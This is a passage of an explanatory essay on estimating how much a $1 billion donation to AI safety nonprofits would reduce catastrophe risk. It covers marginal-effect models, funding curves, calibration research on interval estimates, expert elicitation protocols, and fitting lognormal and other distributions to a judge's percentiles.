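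The starting probabilities also depended on who did the research. When the company gave three of the proposals to an ordinary Claude Code agent, the agent put ControlAI's chance without a donation at 55% instead of 39%, partly because it accepted the group's own count of supporters. For the GPAI Policy Lab, which works on ways to verify how companies train AI, the agent's figure was 28% and FutureSearch's was 11%. These differences of 16 and 17 points are about as large as the gains most of the donations are supposed to produce.

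### Marginal and average effect

On FutureSearch's numbers, the first $250,000 for ControlAI adds 15 percentage points, or 6 per $100,000. The next $750,000 adds 16, or about 2 per $100,000. Someone deciding whether to add that $750,000 needs this lower, marginal rate rather than the average of 3.1 per $100,000 over the full $1 million.

The simplest version of the microdooms model shows how to get from an assumption about a whole field to the effect of one more worker. It assumes that 350 people work on AI safety, that an ideal workforce would have 100,000, and that this ideal workforce would cut the risk by 20 percentage points compared with having nobody. The reduction grows with the logarithm of the workforce, so each doubling removes the same amount of risk. One formula that fits this description, for a workforce of n people, is

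R(n) = 0.20 × ln(1 + n) / ln(1 + 100,000)

The 1 is there because the logarithm of zero doesn't exist, and it makes R(0) equal zero. The effect of one more worker is the difference between R(351) and R(350):

0.20 × ln(352 / 351) / ln(100,001) = 0.20 × 0.002845 / 11.513 ≈ 0.000049

That is 49 microdooms, or about half a basis point. The formula also implies that the existing 350 workers have removed 10.2 of the 20 percentage points, an average of 291 microdooms each, which is about six times as much as the next worker would remove.

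The ambiguous phrase "reduces risk by 20 points" is easy to misread as the benefit of growing from today's 350 workers to 100,000, rather than from zero to 100,000. The denominator is then ln(100,001 / 351), or 5.652, and one more worker averts 101 microdooms, about twice as many as when starting from zero. Neither starting point is obviously right. Starting from zero credits the existing workers with a very large reduction in risk, including 1.2 percentage points for the first person ever to work on AI safety. Starting from 350 assumes that 20 points of removable risk remain, however much the field has already done.

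The post also has a linear version and a Pareto version. In the linear version, growing from 350 people to 10,000 removes 10 percentage points of risk, with each added person removing the same amount. In the Pareto version, described in the first section, a tenth of the workers have 90% of the impact. It is named after a skewed distribution often used for incomes.

| Version | Whose effect | Microdooms |
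|---|---|---|
| Linear | The next worker | 10 |
| Logarithmic, measured from zero | The next worker | 49 |
| Logarithmic, measured from 350 | The next worker | 101 |
| Pareto | A current worker at the 10th percentile | 14 |
| Pareto | The median current worker | 31 |
| Pareto | The mean current worker | 286 |

The Pareto mean is the current workforce's assumed 10 percentage points divided by 350. That is an average effect, so a donor shouldn't use it to value another hire. The skew is still worth keeping, because if the next worker averts 49 microdooms on average and the distribution is as skewed as in the Pareto version, the median recruit averts only about 5.

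To apply the model to the running example, suppose one more career costs $1.5 million, or $150,000 a year for ten years. The gift then pays for 667 careers. Multiplying 667 by 49 microdooms gives about 330 basis points, but this assumes the 667th recruit does as much good as the first. Following the curve from 350 workers to 1,017 instead gives 185 basis points. The count of 350 is also out of date. If the workforce is now 3,500, the same gift removes about 30 basis points of risk. All of these estimates are proportional to the assumed 20 percentage points. The post gives no evidence for that assumption and describes its models as extremely naive.

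Diminishing returns matter less if the nonprofits have longer to spend the money. If the benefit rises with the logarithm of spending, and other giving continues at $1.85 billion a year, the extra billion spent over three years has 92% of the benefit it would have if every dollar did as much as the first. Spending it all in one year would lower that to 80%.

### Asking for the whole curve

A judge can describe diminishing returns directly by giving a marginal rate at several points. For the running example, a judge might think the money reduces risk at a rate of 20 basis points per $1 billion for the first dollar, 14 after $250 million, 10 after $500 million and 6 by the end. Joining these points with straight lines and adding up the area underneath gives 11.25 basis points for the whole gift. If the judge had earlier answered "20", that was probably the rate for the first dollar.

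The Survival and Flourishing Fund has used curves like this for years to divide money among applicants. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which twelve evaluators gave each application a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. The evaluators revised their curves as they discussed the applications, and the round ended with recommendations for $34.33 million, mostly for AI safety. In the basic version, an evaluator sets the value of the first dollar, the point where more money becomes useless, and how the line between them bends. If the line is straight and reaches zero at $1 million, the dollar at $500,000 is worth half as much as the first, and the first $500,000 does three quarters of the good. Software then allocates the money in small steps, each time to the applicant whose next dollar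 is worth most.

With the whole curve, the fund can answer questions it didn't originally ask. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) reuses the curves to show where another $5 million or $15 million would go. With $5 million more, the biosecurity group SecureBio would get $780,000 and METR, which tests AI models, would get $220,000. With $15 million more, SecureBio would get $950,000 and METR $1.21 million. A single score for each organisation couldn't have shown that METR would get less than SecureBio from the smaller sum but more from the larger one.

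The curves don't measure how much risk the money removes, because only their relative values matter. An evaluator who doubled every curve would recommend the same grants. To get an answer in basis points, an evaluator has to estimate the reduction in risk for at least one point on a curve. The curves also can't rise, so they can't represent projects that achieve little until they reach a certain size, such as a political campaign that needs enough money to advertise nationally.

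They also require a lot of thought from people with little time. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the fund's 2026 evaluators had more than 200 applications to review and a nominal commitment of 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. He spent considerably longer, still felt short of time, and found it hard to make one marginal value reflect many conflicting considerations. Habryka (2026) describes in *Lightcone Commons* a new platform where evaluators instead specify the order in which to fund projects, for example by funding one until another dollar there does no more good than a dollar for the next. This order is enough to divide a budget, but it contains even less information about the size of the effect.

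### Working down from the field or up through steps

A judge who can't estimate the effect directly can break it into parts. The microdooms model starts with the effect of the whole field and then estimates the share due to one more worker. The same approach works for money. Suppose AI safety nonprofits will spend $5.55 billion from 2027 to 2029 without the $1 billion gift, and this spending will lower the risk by 200 basis points. That is an average of 36 basis points per $1 billion. If extra money is a fifth as effective as the average, the gift lowers the risk by about 7 basis points.

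This calculation has only three inputs, and it covers every way the nonprofits might help, including ways the judge hasn't thought of. But one of the inputs is how much worse the future would be if these nonprofits spent nothing, which is nearly as hard to judge as the original question. People who work in the field may also find it hard to believe that this difference is close to zero, and exaggerating it would exaggerate the answer.

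Working up through a chain of steps forces the judge to explain how the money would help. For example:

1. There is a 20% chance that the gift produces a safety technique that nobody would otherwise have in time.
2. If it does, there is a 25% chance that the leading AI companies adopt it.
3. There is a 25% chance that a catastrophe would happen without it.
4. If the companies have adopted the technique and a catastrophe would otherwise happen, there is an 8% chance that the technique prevents it.

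Multiplying these gives 0.001, or 10 basis points. The multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. A judge is most likely to forget this at the fourth step. A technique might have an 8% chance of making a decisive difference across all the worlds the judge can imagine, but AI systems are probably unusually hard to control in a world heading for catastrophe. If the chance in those worlds is only 2%, the answer falls to 2.5 basis points.

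Other links between steps raise the answer. In many of its 18 forecasts, FutureSearch lowered the probabilities because governments and AI companies rarely give formal credit to outside work. If they are more receptive than this, many steps become easier at once. Suppose each step has a 60% chance in the half of all possible worlds where they are receptive, and only a 5% chance in the other half. The average chance for a single step is 32.5%. Multiplying that average by itself gives a 10.6% chance of completing two steps, but the true figure is 18.1%. For four steps, multiplication gives 1.1%, but the true figure is 6.5%, almost six times as high.

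For any two uncertain quantities X and Y, the general rule is

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

where E stands for the mean and Cov for the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. In the example with two steps, the covariance is 7.6 percentage points, exactly the gap between 10.6% and 18.1% apart from rounding. A judge doesn't need to estimate covariances. It is usually easier to name the shared cause, work through the chain separately for receptive and unreceptive worlds, and average the results at the end.

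Dependence between separate projects works differently, because a donor adds the projects' effects instead of multiplying them. If the gift pays for 100 projects that don't overlap, their expected total effect is the same whether or not they tend to succeed together. If they do, total failure and very large success are both more likely.

Adding detail to a chain doesn't by itself make it more accurate. If ten steps each have a true probability of 90%, the chance of completing all of them is 35%. A judge who is slightly too cautious and puts each at 80% gets 11%. Small errors in the same direction compound, and someone who wants to seem careful will tend to choose numbers that are too low at every step. A long chain also describes only one route. The same billion might train a future regulator, or expose a dangerous product before its release, and a judge who multiplies through a single route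 gives those possibilities a value of zero. A chain can also leave out a necessary step, which makes the estimate too high. The most common omission is probably the chance that someone else would have done the work anyway.

No chain of steps can cover everything. *Forecasting the way I think about it*, by a forecaster at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes forecasting as imagining possible worlds and accepts that nobody can imagine them all. Three or four steps are usually enough to show where the money is supposed to matter, and a separate allowance can cover other routes. A judge can then compare the result with a top-down estimate made on another day. If the chain gives 0.1 basis points and the top-down estimate is 7, the first things to check are whether the chain has missed the main route and whether the 200 basis points credited to the whole field were plausible.

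## Asking people for wide ranges

Working down from the whole field gave about 7 basis points for the extra $1 billion, and the chain of steps gave 10 or 2.5. Anyone who picks one of these numbers still has to say how far off it could be, and most people greatly understate this. When psychologists ask people for ranges that should contain the truth nine times in ten, the ranges typically contain it about half the time.

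### How narrow the ranges are

The usual test is to ask people factual questions whose answers they can only estimate. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked participants questions such as when a hot air balloon first flew. Participants gave a low and a high estimate, aiming for a set level of confidence that the answer lay between the two. The answer fell inside the range far less often than it should have. In some cases, the ranges were only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

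Asking people for more confidence doesn't widen their ranges much. *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005) reports five experiments in which people gave ranges of about the same width whether the instructions called for high or low confidence. Participants' own confidence in a supposed 90% range could be 50% or less, and the share of ranges that contained the truth was lower still.

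Knowing the subject doesn't make people's ranges wide enough either. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California San Diego about both the IT industry and the university, so each group was expert in one topic and new to the other. The experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident. A funder should therefore expect people who run AI safety organisations to give better central guesses than outsiders but to be about as overconfident in their ranges.

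Small language models have also given ranges that are too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested several cheap models on estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the right order of magnitude only 65% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 63% for 90% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges, so asking for more confidence barely helped, much as with people. The paper corrected this by measuring how badly the ranges missed on one set of questions and widening the ranges on another set to match. Today's models may do better, but a funder should test an AI forecaster before using it. The correction also needs questions with known answers, which don't exist for grants and extinction risk.

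Some researchers think the literature exaggerates human overconfidence. A forum post co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern points out that the result depends on the method. In one experiment, 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave each range as a single answer, and 57% when they estimated the two ends separately, though both methods should give the same range. When people instead answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer, they are overconfident mainly on hard tests. That is a fair objection to calling people overconfident in general, but it offers little reassurance here, because estimating how $1 billion would change extinction risk is extremely hard. The experiment also means that an interviewer can get better ranges by asking for the two ends separately.

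### An interview with one judge

Practice before the interview helps. Open Philanthropy reviewed the research on calibration and concluded that training can improve it greatly in a short time. It also paid developers to build a training game for its staff, and anyone can now play it. The practice questions have known answers, so the training may carry over only partly to questions about extinction.

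The interviewer and the judge read the question together and agree on its details. This makes different judges' ranges comparable, but it won't widen them.

**The judge lists reasons for very small and very large effects** before naming any number. The support for this step is indirect. Psychologists have long used a technique called "consider the opposite", in which people look for reasons why their answer might be wrong. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) reports Soll and Klayman's suggestion that asking separately about the low and high ends of a range works in a similar way, because people draw on more evidence. Writing out reasons in both directions should lead them to consider the evidence more thoroughly.

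**Interviewers should ask for the extremes before the best guess**, because someone who has just said "5" tends to set the ends of the range close to 5. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts gave a realistic lower limit, then an upper limit, then a best guess, and finally their confidence that the range contained the truth. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, a big improvement on earlier studies. But the method also let experts choose their own level of confidence, so the order may not explain the improvement.

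**The interviewer asks for each percentile separately.** They ask which value the effect has only a 5% chance of falling below, write down the answer, and then ask which value it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. This step has the best support. Besides the rise from 39% to 57%, Teigen and Jørgensen got wider ranges by asking separate "more than" and "less than" questions, and also by asking for improbable values instead of probable ones.

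Alternatively, a funder can divide all possible values into boxes and ask the judge to spread 100% of probability across them. In a doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, Haran had the same people use this method, give ordinary 90% ranges, and give 5th and 95th percentiles separately. The ranges from the boxes contained the truth significantly more often than those from either of the other methods. However, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, which drew on 1,147 participants, found in simulations that it takes fewer percentile questions than probability questions to identify skilled forecasters. A funder who interviews only a few judges could ask for percentiles and use boxes as a check.

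**An interviewer can test each percentile with a bet.** The judge imagines that a referee will one day announce the true effect, and chooses between two bets that each pay $1,000. The first pays if the effect is above the judge's stated 95th percentile, and the second pays if the judge draws the one red ball from a bag of twenty. If the percentile matches the judge's beliefs, the two bets look equally good. A judge who prefers the first bet thinks the effect has more than a 5% chance of being that large, so the percentile is too low, and the interviewer raises it until the judge has no preference. At the lower end, the first bet pays if the effect is below the stated percentile, and a judge who prefers it has set the percentile too high, so the interviewer lowers it until the judge has no preference.

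The bet can expose a range that the judge doesn't really believe, but not possibilities that the judge has never thought of. Teigen and Jørgensen's experiments suggest that many people give ranges they don't really believe. Participants were still overconfident even when they said they were only 50% sure.

**The interviewer asks what would explain a value outside the range.** The interviewer says that the true effect turned out to be ten times the upper end and asks what happened. If the judge quickly thinks of a plausible explanation, the range is probably too narrow. The interviewer then asks the same about a value far below the lower end. The evidence for this step is also borrowed from "consider the opposite". A vivid story can seem more probable than it is, so the judge should change the range only if the explanation is new and reasonably likely, and should repeat the bet afterwards.

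### When judges should talk to each other

A funder with several judges has to decide how much they interact and when. Four established protocols handle this differently.

| Protocol | Before any discussion | Contact between judges | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework) | Each judge privately writes down a range and percentiles | A facilitator leads a discussion of the differences | One distribution that the group agrees a rational, impartial observer would hold |
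| IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) | Each judge gives private estimates, usually with the lower limit first | Judges see one another's anonymous answers and discuss the reasons | Private second estimates, which the organiser averages |
| Cooke's classical method | Each judge answers the real question and test questions with known answers | Little or none over the estimates themselves | A combination that gives more weight to judges who did well on the test questions |
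| Delphi | Each judge answers anonymously | Only through a moderator, who sends round summaries and reasons between rounds | The last round's answers, often as a median |

Discussion can correct mistakes, but it also lets people copy each other. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, discussed its 2022 tournament. The AI experts' forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% in private to 3% by the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger wouldn't put much weight on this as evidence of persuasion, because the experts may have been responding to news at the time.

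The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* describes a later project in which forecasters learned the results of a randomised trial on whether language models help people with laboratory work, and also saw each other's forecasts. Their estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak then spanned a notably narrower range. The trial results gave them a good reason to converge, but seeing other people's numbers without new arguments or facts would not have.

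IDEA is probably the easiest protocol to use for estimating the effect of a grant. It needs only one discussion, and the judges end with separate answers. SHELF produces a single distribution, which is convenient for calculation but could hide that two judges differ by a factor of a hundred. Cooke's method needs test questions that resemble the real one, and these are hard to find. The funder should keep the ranges that judges wrote before they talked, whichever protocol is used.

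### Very small probabilities

If a judge thinks the gift lowers the risk by 5 basis points, that is a change of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. People are bad at telling numbers this small apart, and the way they write their answers can matter more than their beliefs about the subject.

The clearest example is a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its tournament, which asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, close to what the experts and superforecasters had said. The institute then asked members of the same sample to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time it also showed them the probabilities of ten reference events, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn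 becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much each mattered. In another round, the institute removed the least likely reference events. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several people then chose the lowest probability left on the list. They may have meant only that the risk was very low. Percentages can distort answers in the other direction, because people who think in whole numbers between 1 and 99 have no easy way to express 1 in 100,000. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI but put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

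Neither set of answers is known to be the true one. As of September 2024, the institute hadn't repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters, whose answers would probably shift less because they have usually thought about the risk before. Karger also mentioned early results, from a few hundred people, in which some ways of asking about rare events with known frequencies produced more accurate answers than others. Until such work identifies a best method, an interviewer can ask for the same number in more than one format and have the judge reconcile any large difference.

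Writing "1 in 2,000" and "1 in 20,000" makes a tenfold difference easier to notice than 0.05% and 0.005% do. These figures are almost the same as odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A 25% risk is odds of 1 to 3, and a 1 in 2,000 chance is odds of 1 to 1,999.

A logarithmic scale also helps. If a judge marks the effect on an ordinary 100-millimetre line that runs from 0 to 100 basis points, every value below 1 basis point has to fit into the first millimetre. On a logarithmic line of the same length that runs from 0.01 to 100, each tenfold step gets 25 millimetres, so there is as much room between 0.1 and 1 as between 10 and 100. A logarithmic line can't show zero or negative values, so the interviewer has to ask separately for the chance that the money does nothing or increases the risk.

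Reference events should cover the whole range of plausible answers, or they will push judges towards one end. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues) gives the annual risk of death in the United States as 1 in 3.5 million for terrorist attacks, 1 in 8 million for floods and 1 in 9 million for earthquakes. All three are below 0.003 basis points, so on their own they would encourage very low answers. Runs of heads from a fair coin are more flexible because their probabilities are exact and cover every order of magnitude.

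| Heads in a row | Probability | Basis points |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 in 128 | 78 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 39 |
| 11 | 1 in 2,048 | 4.9 |
| 14 | 1 in 16,384 | 0.61 |
| 17 | 1 in 131,072 | 0.076 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.0095 |

### Risk with and without safeguards

Researchers have asked experts how much particular safeguards would reduce the probability of a catastrophe, which is close to asking what a grant would do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They estimated it first as things stood and then under various assumptions about AI.

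The median expert put the baseline annual risk at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if, in that scenario, AI companies also protected their models against misuse and companies selling synthetic genetic material had to screen customers and orders. Going by the difference between the last two medians, the safeguards cut the annual risk by 85 basis points, or about two thirds.

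Subtracting medians can give the wrong answer, because the median expert may be a different person each time. Suppose three experts put the risk without safeguards at 0.5%, 1.25% and 5%, and the risk with them at 0.4%, 1.2% and 0.2% respectively. The medians are 1.25% and 0.4%, as in the study, so the difference is 85 basis points. But the reductions for each expert are 10, 5 and 480 basis points, so the median reduction is only 10. An interviewer should work out each expert's reduction before summarising the group.

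The study's format works well for safeguards because their expected effects are large, but it would work badly for the $1 billion gift. Few people can distinguish a 25% risk from a 24.95% risk, and a judge who rounds to the nearest percentage point will report an effect of either zero or 100 basis points. The interviewer should ask directly for the reduction in risk.

Another approach is to ask how much risk a highly effective safeguard would remove, and then how likely money is to bring it about. If the safeguards would remove 85 basis points of annual risk in the influenza scenario, a campaign that made them one percentage point more likely would remove 0.85 basis points. The study didn't include a question about how much a campaign could do for a given sum, which may be harder to estimate than the safeguards' effect. As with the gift, the question should be about the effect of introducing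 the safeguard, not about learning that a government has adopted it.

The experts were badly wrong about one of the scenarios. Most of them thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. An interviewer could mention this to any judge who is confident about what AI will be able to do when the nonprofits spend the money.

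### The interview for the $1 billion gift

In this invented interview, the judge advises donors and hasn't looked at the published estimates. Before the interview begins, the interviewer asks for a 90% range with no preparation, and the judge says 2 to 13 basis points.

They then read the question together, and the judge realises that the first answer was about extinction alone and a gift spent in one year.

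The judge thinks the effect could be very small because other donors may cut back, the field may not have enough good people to hire, and AI companies may ignore what the nonprofits produce. The problem might also be so hard, or so easy, that the money makes no difference. The judge thinks the effect could be very large because AI agents could soon turn money into safety research without much hiring, and because a single technique or law could matter enormously if it arrives just before the most dangerous systems. Asked about harm, the judge gives a 2% chance that the gift increases the risk, for instance by paying for research that mainly speeds up AI development.

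The interviewer asks the judge for the extremes on a logarithmic scale. The judge can fairly easily imagine an effect as small as 0.1 basis points or as large as 100, and then puts the 5th percentile at 1 basis point and the 95th at 30.

The bets lead the judge to widen the range from 1–30 basis points to 0.5–50. The judge first chooses between two bets, one that pays $1,000 if the effect is below 1 basis point and one that pays $1,000 if the red ball comes out of the bag. The judge prefers to bet on the effect, because so many of the reasons for a small effect seem realistic, but has no preference when the threshold is lowered to 0.5. The judge therefore gives a 5% chance to an effect below 0.5, which includes the 2% chance of harm. At the upper end, the judge would rather bet on an effect above 30 than on the bag, and is indifferent at 50. The judge chooses 5 as the median because the effect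 seems equally likely to be above or below it.

The interviewer now says that the true effect was 500 basis points and asks for an explanation. The judge suggests that the gift paid for the one method that kept advanced AI under control, and that nobody else would have paid for it in time. The judge had already considered something like this, thinks it very unlikely, and leaves the 95th percentile at 50. The judge had also allowed for an effect of 0.05 basis points, which would mean that other donors had withdrawn nearly as much as the gift added, or that nothing the nonprofits did had mattered.

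| | Basis points | Same change as a chance | Catastrophes in 20,000 worlds, without and with the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 in 20,000 | 5,000 and 4,999 |
| Median | 5 | 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 and 4,990 |
| 95th percentile | 50 | 1 in 200 | 5,000 and 4,900 |

The judge now thinks the effect has about a 50% chance of being in the first range, 2 to 13, as Teigen and Jørgensen's title suggests. A mechanical correction gives a similar result. If the first range was only 40% as wide as it should have been on a logarithmic scale, stretching it around its midpoint gives about 0.5 to 53. That agreement is partly luck, because Soll and Klayman's 40% was for their worst cases and for quite different questions.

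The judge's final 90% range runs from 0.5 to 50 basis points, a factor of 100. It includes the earlier calculated estimates of 2.5, 7 and 10 basis points and the published best guesses, which run from 4 to 40. A donor can't yet use the range in an expected-value calculation, because that requires the mean, which depends on the shape of the whole distribution.

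## Turning a range into a distribution and a mean

The judge in the interview ended with a 5th percentile of 0.5 basis points, a median of 5 and a 95th percentile of 50. A donor needs the mean, because it is the fall in the probability of catastrophe that these beliefs imply. The mean depends heavily on how probability is distributed above 50 basis points, but the judge has said only that the total chance of a value in that range is 5%.

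### Fitting a lognormal

The usual choice is a lognormal distribution, which takes only positive values and follows a bell curve once they are converted to logarithms. It suits quantities that come from multiplying several uncertain factors together, as the chain of steps did. Two formulas are enough:

σ = ln(95th percentile / median) / 1.645

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

Here σ (sigma) measures the spread on the logarithmic scale, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its 95th percentile. For the judge's numbers:

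1. Dividing 50 by 5 gives 10, and the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303.
2. Dividing 2.303 by 1.645 gives a σ of 1.40.
3. Half of σ² is 0.98, and exp(0.98) is 2.66.
4. Multiplying the median of 5 by 2.66 gives a mean of 13.3 basis points.

We can check the lognormal against the judge's 5th percentile. A lognormal is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so if the 95th percentile is ten times the median, the 5th must be a tenth of the median, which is the 0.5 the judge gave. The mean implies that the gift would prevent about 27 catastrophes in 20,000 worlds, while the median implies 10.

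The calculation assumes that the judge's 5 is a median, but some people give an average as their best guess. *The Effect Size in Uncertainty Analysis* describes the same problem in health economics, where analysts build a lognormal around a published relative risk and find that the mean of their simulated values is always higher than the published figure. If the judge's 5 were a mean, the median would be 1.9.

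If the judge raises the 95th percentile to 200 and keeps the median at 5, the mean rises a lot.

| | 95th percentile of 50 | 95th percentile of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 1.40 | 2.24 |
| 5th percentile (bp) | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Median (bp) | 5 | 5 |
| Mean (bp) | 13 | 62 |
| Chance that the effect is below the mean | 76% | 87% |
| Share of the mean from the top 5% of outcomes | 40% | 72.5% |

The last row shows the share of the mean that comes from the top 5% of the distribution. For a lognormal, this share is Φ(σ − 1.645), where Φ is the proportion of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. With the higher percentile, nearly three quarters of the mean comes from outcomes that the judge gives a one in twenty chance.

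The new fit also moves the 5th percentile from 0.5 to 0.125, although the judge never changed it. A lognormal has two parameters, so it can't match three percentiles unless they are symmetric on a log scale. One remedy is to use a σ of 1.40 below the median and 2.24 above it. This matches all three of the judge's percentiles and gives almost the same mean, 62 basis points, because very small effects add little to an average.

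Fitting the distribution to the two ends of the range and ignoring the judge's median is riskier. Some simulation tools work this way, including squiggle.c, whose notes are titled *Folk Wisdom*. With this method, a range from 0.5 to 200 gives a median of 10, twice the judge's median, and a mean of 53.

### The missing ceiling

A lognormal has no upper limit, but the gift can't reduce a baseline risk of 25% by more than 2,500 basis points. When the 95th percentile is 200 basis points, the fitted curve gives a chance of about 1 in 360 that the effect exceeds this maximum, and those impossible cases account for 30% of the mean.

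Counting each value above the ceiling as 2,500 basis points lowers the mean from 62 to about 50. Deleting those values would lower it to about 43, but would wrongly treat the most optimistic cases as no better than average. When the 95th percentile is 50, the ceiling hardly matters, because the chance of exceeding it is about 1 in 220,000 and the mean stays at 13.3.

The true ceiling is probably much lower than 2,500 basis points, since an effect that large would mean the gift eliminated the entire 25% risk. A judge might think that $1 billion could never remove more than a fifth of the risk, or 500 basis points. That cap lowers the mean by two fifths, to about 36, without changing the judge's median or 95th percentile, so it's worth asking every judge for the largest effect they consider possible.

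### Other shapes

A cap piles up probability at a single value, which looks odd if the judge has no reason to expect exactly 500 or 2,500 basis points. A bounded distribution approaches the ceiling gradually. One option is the logit-normal, in which the log-odds of the share of risk removed follow a bell curve. It behaves like a lognormal when the share is small, and it can't exceed 100%.

Sempere suggests beta distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. A beta can also be capped at the ceiling, but it may put a lot of probability very close to zero. A beta fitted to the judge's median of 5 basis points and 95th percentile of 50 has a mean of about 12, close to the lognormal's, but its 5th percentile is about 0.02, compared with 0.5 for the lognormal.

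A mixture is better when the very large effects have a different cause from the ordinary ones. The judge imagined that the gift might pay for the one method that kept advanced AI under control. Suppose this has a 1% chance of happening and would reduce the risk by 500 basis points, and that the effect otherwise follows the original lognormal. The mean is then 0.99 × 13.3 + 0.01 × 500, or about 18 basis points. This scenario contributes 5 of the 18, and anyone who doubts it can remove it.

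The heaviest tail in common use is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a value falls by the same factor each time the value is multiplied by ten. Above the median, it can take the form

P(effect > x) = 0.5 × (5/x)^α

where a smaller α means a heavier tail. Between 5 and 50 basis points, the judge's value rises tenfold and the chance of exceeding it falls tenfold, from 50% to 5%, so α is exactly 1. A power law with an α of 1 or less has an infinite mean. Every further tenfold step, from 50 to 500 or from 500 to 5,000, adds the same 5.8 basis points to the average, and without a ceiling the steps never end.

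| Shape | Mean if the 95th percentile is 50 | Mean if the 95th percentile is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, no ceiling | 13 | 62 |
| Lognormal, capped at 2,500 bp | 13 | 50 |
| Lognormal, capped at 500 bp | 13 | 36 |
| Logit-normal, approaching 2,500 bp | 13 | 44 |
| Power law above the median, no ceiling | Infinite | Infinite |
| Power law above the median, capped at 2,500 bp | 19 | 66 |

If a judge's 95th percentile is 50 basis points, any sensible distribution with a ceiling has a mean between 13 and 19 basis points, and a plain lognormal is good enough. The choice of shape and ceiling matters more when the 95th percentile is 200, where it changes the mean by a factor of nearly two.

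A lognormal and a power law both match the judge's answers at 5 and 50 basis points, but the lognormal gives a 1 in 2,000 chance of an effect above 500 basis points, while the power law gives 1 in 200. To help choose between them, the interviewer can also ask whether an effect that large seems about as likely as getting eleven heads in a row or closer to eight. A power law makes sense if the judge thinks a few projects might have far larger effects than all the rest and can't name a size above which an effect becomes implausible.

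### Money that changes nothing

The judge thought the problem might be so hard, or so easy, that the money would make no difference. A lognormal can't include an effect of exactly zero, so the usual solution is to assign some probability to zero and spread the rest over positive values.

The interviewer has to find out whether the judge's percentiles include the cases where the money has no effect. Suppose another judge gives a median of 5, a 95th percentile of 50, and a 40% chance that the gift changes nothing. If the percentiles describe only the cases where the money matters, the mean is 60% of 13.3, or 8 basis points. If they describe all cases, the nonzero effects have to be larger to keep the overall median at 5, and the mean is 12.5. The judge in the interview can't have meant a 40% chance of no effect, because a 5th percentile of 0.5 allows at most a 5% chance of zero.

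For some projects, almost all of the probability is on having no effect. In the Rethink Priorities calculator, the small-scale AI misalignment project has a default 96.4% chance of having no effect. A lognormal can't be fitted to this distribution's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, because all three are zero.

### Money that backfires

The judge also gave a 2% chance that the gift increases the risk. An average increase of 13 basis points, about the same as the expected benefit, would lower the mean by only 0.3 basis points. The increase would have to average about 660 basis points, or 6.6 percentage points, to cancel the benefit. But a judge who gives harm a 30% chance, and expects it to be as large on average as the benefit would otherwise be, should put the mean at 40% (70% minus 30%) of 13.3, or about 5 basis points.

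The main reason to expect harm is that AI safety funding may speed up AI development. In Sempere's account, warnings that AI will be extremely powerful may attract people who want the power and care little about the danger. He points out that the rationality community, an online movement that took up AI risk early, was involved in the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The success of those companies drew in imitators such as Mistral and Inflection AI.

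Critics also argue that research on getting AI models to follow instructions makes the models easier to sell, and that the revenue pays for more powerful ones. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter, describes a tension in the community between advancing highly capable AI through leading companies and doing so for the sake of safety.

Sempere offers three replies. A donor can restrict grants to work that is unlikely to do harm, such as interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, though he concedes that safety work can still advertise the power of AI. A donor can also accept some chance of harm and subtract it from the expected benefit. Finally, drawing attention to AI may no longer matter, even if it was harmful in the past, because everyone is already paying attention.

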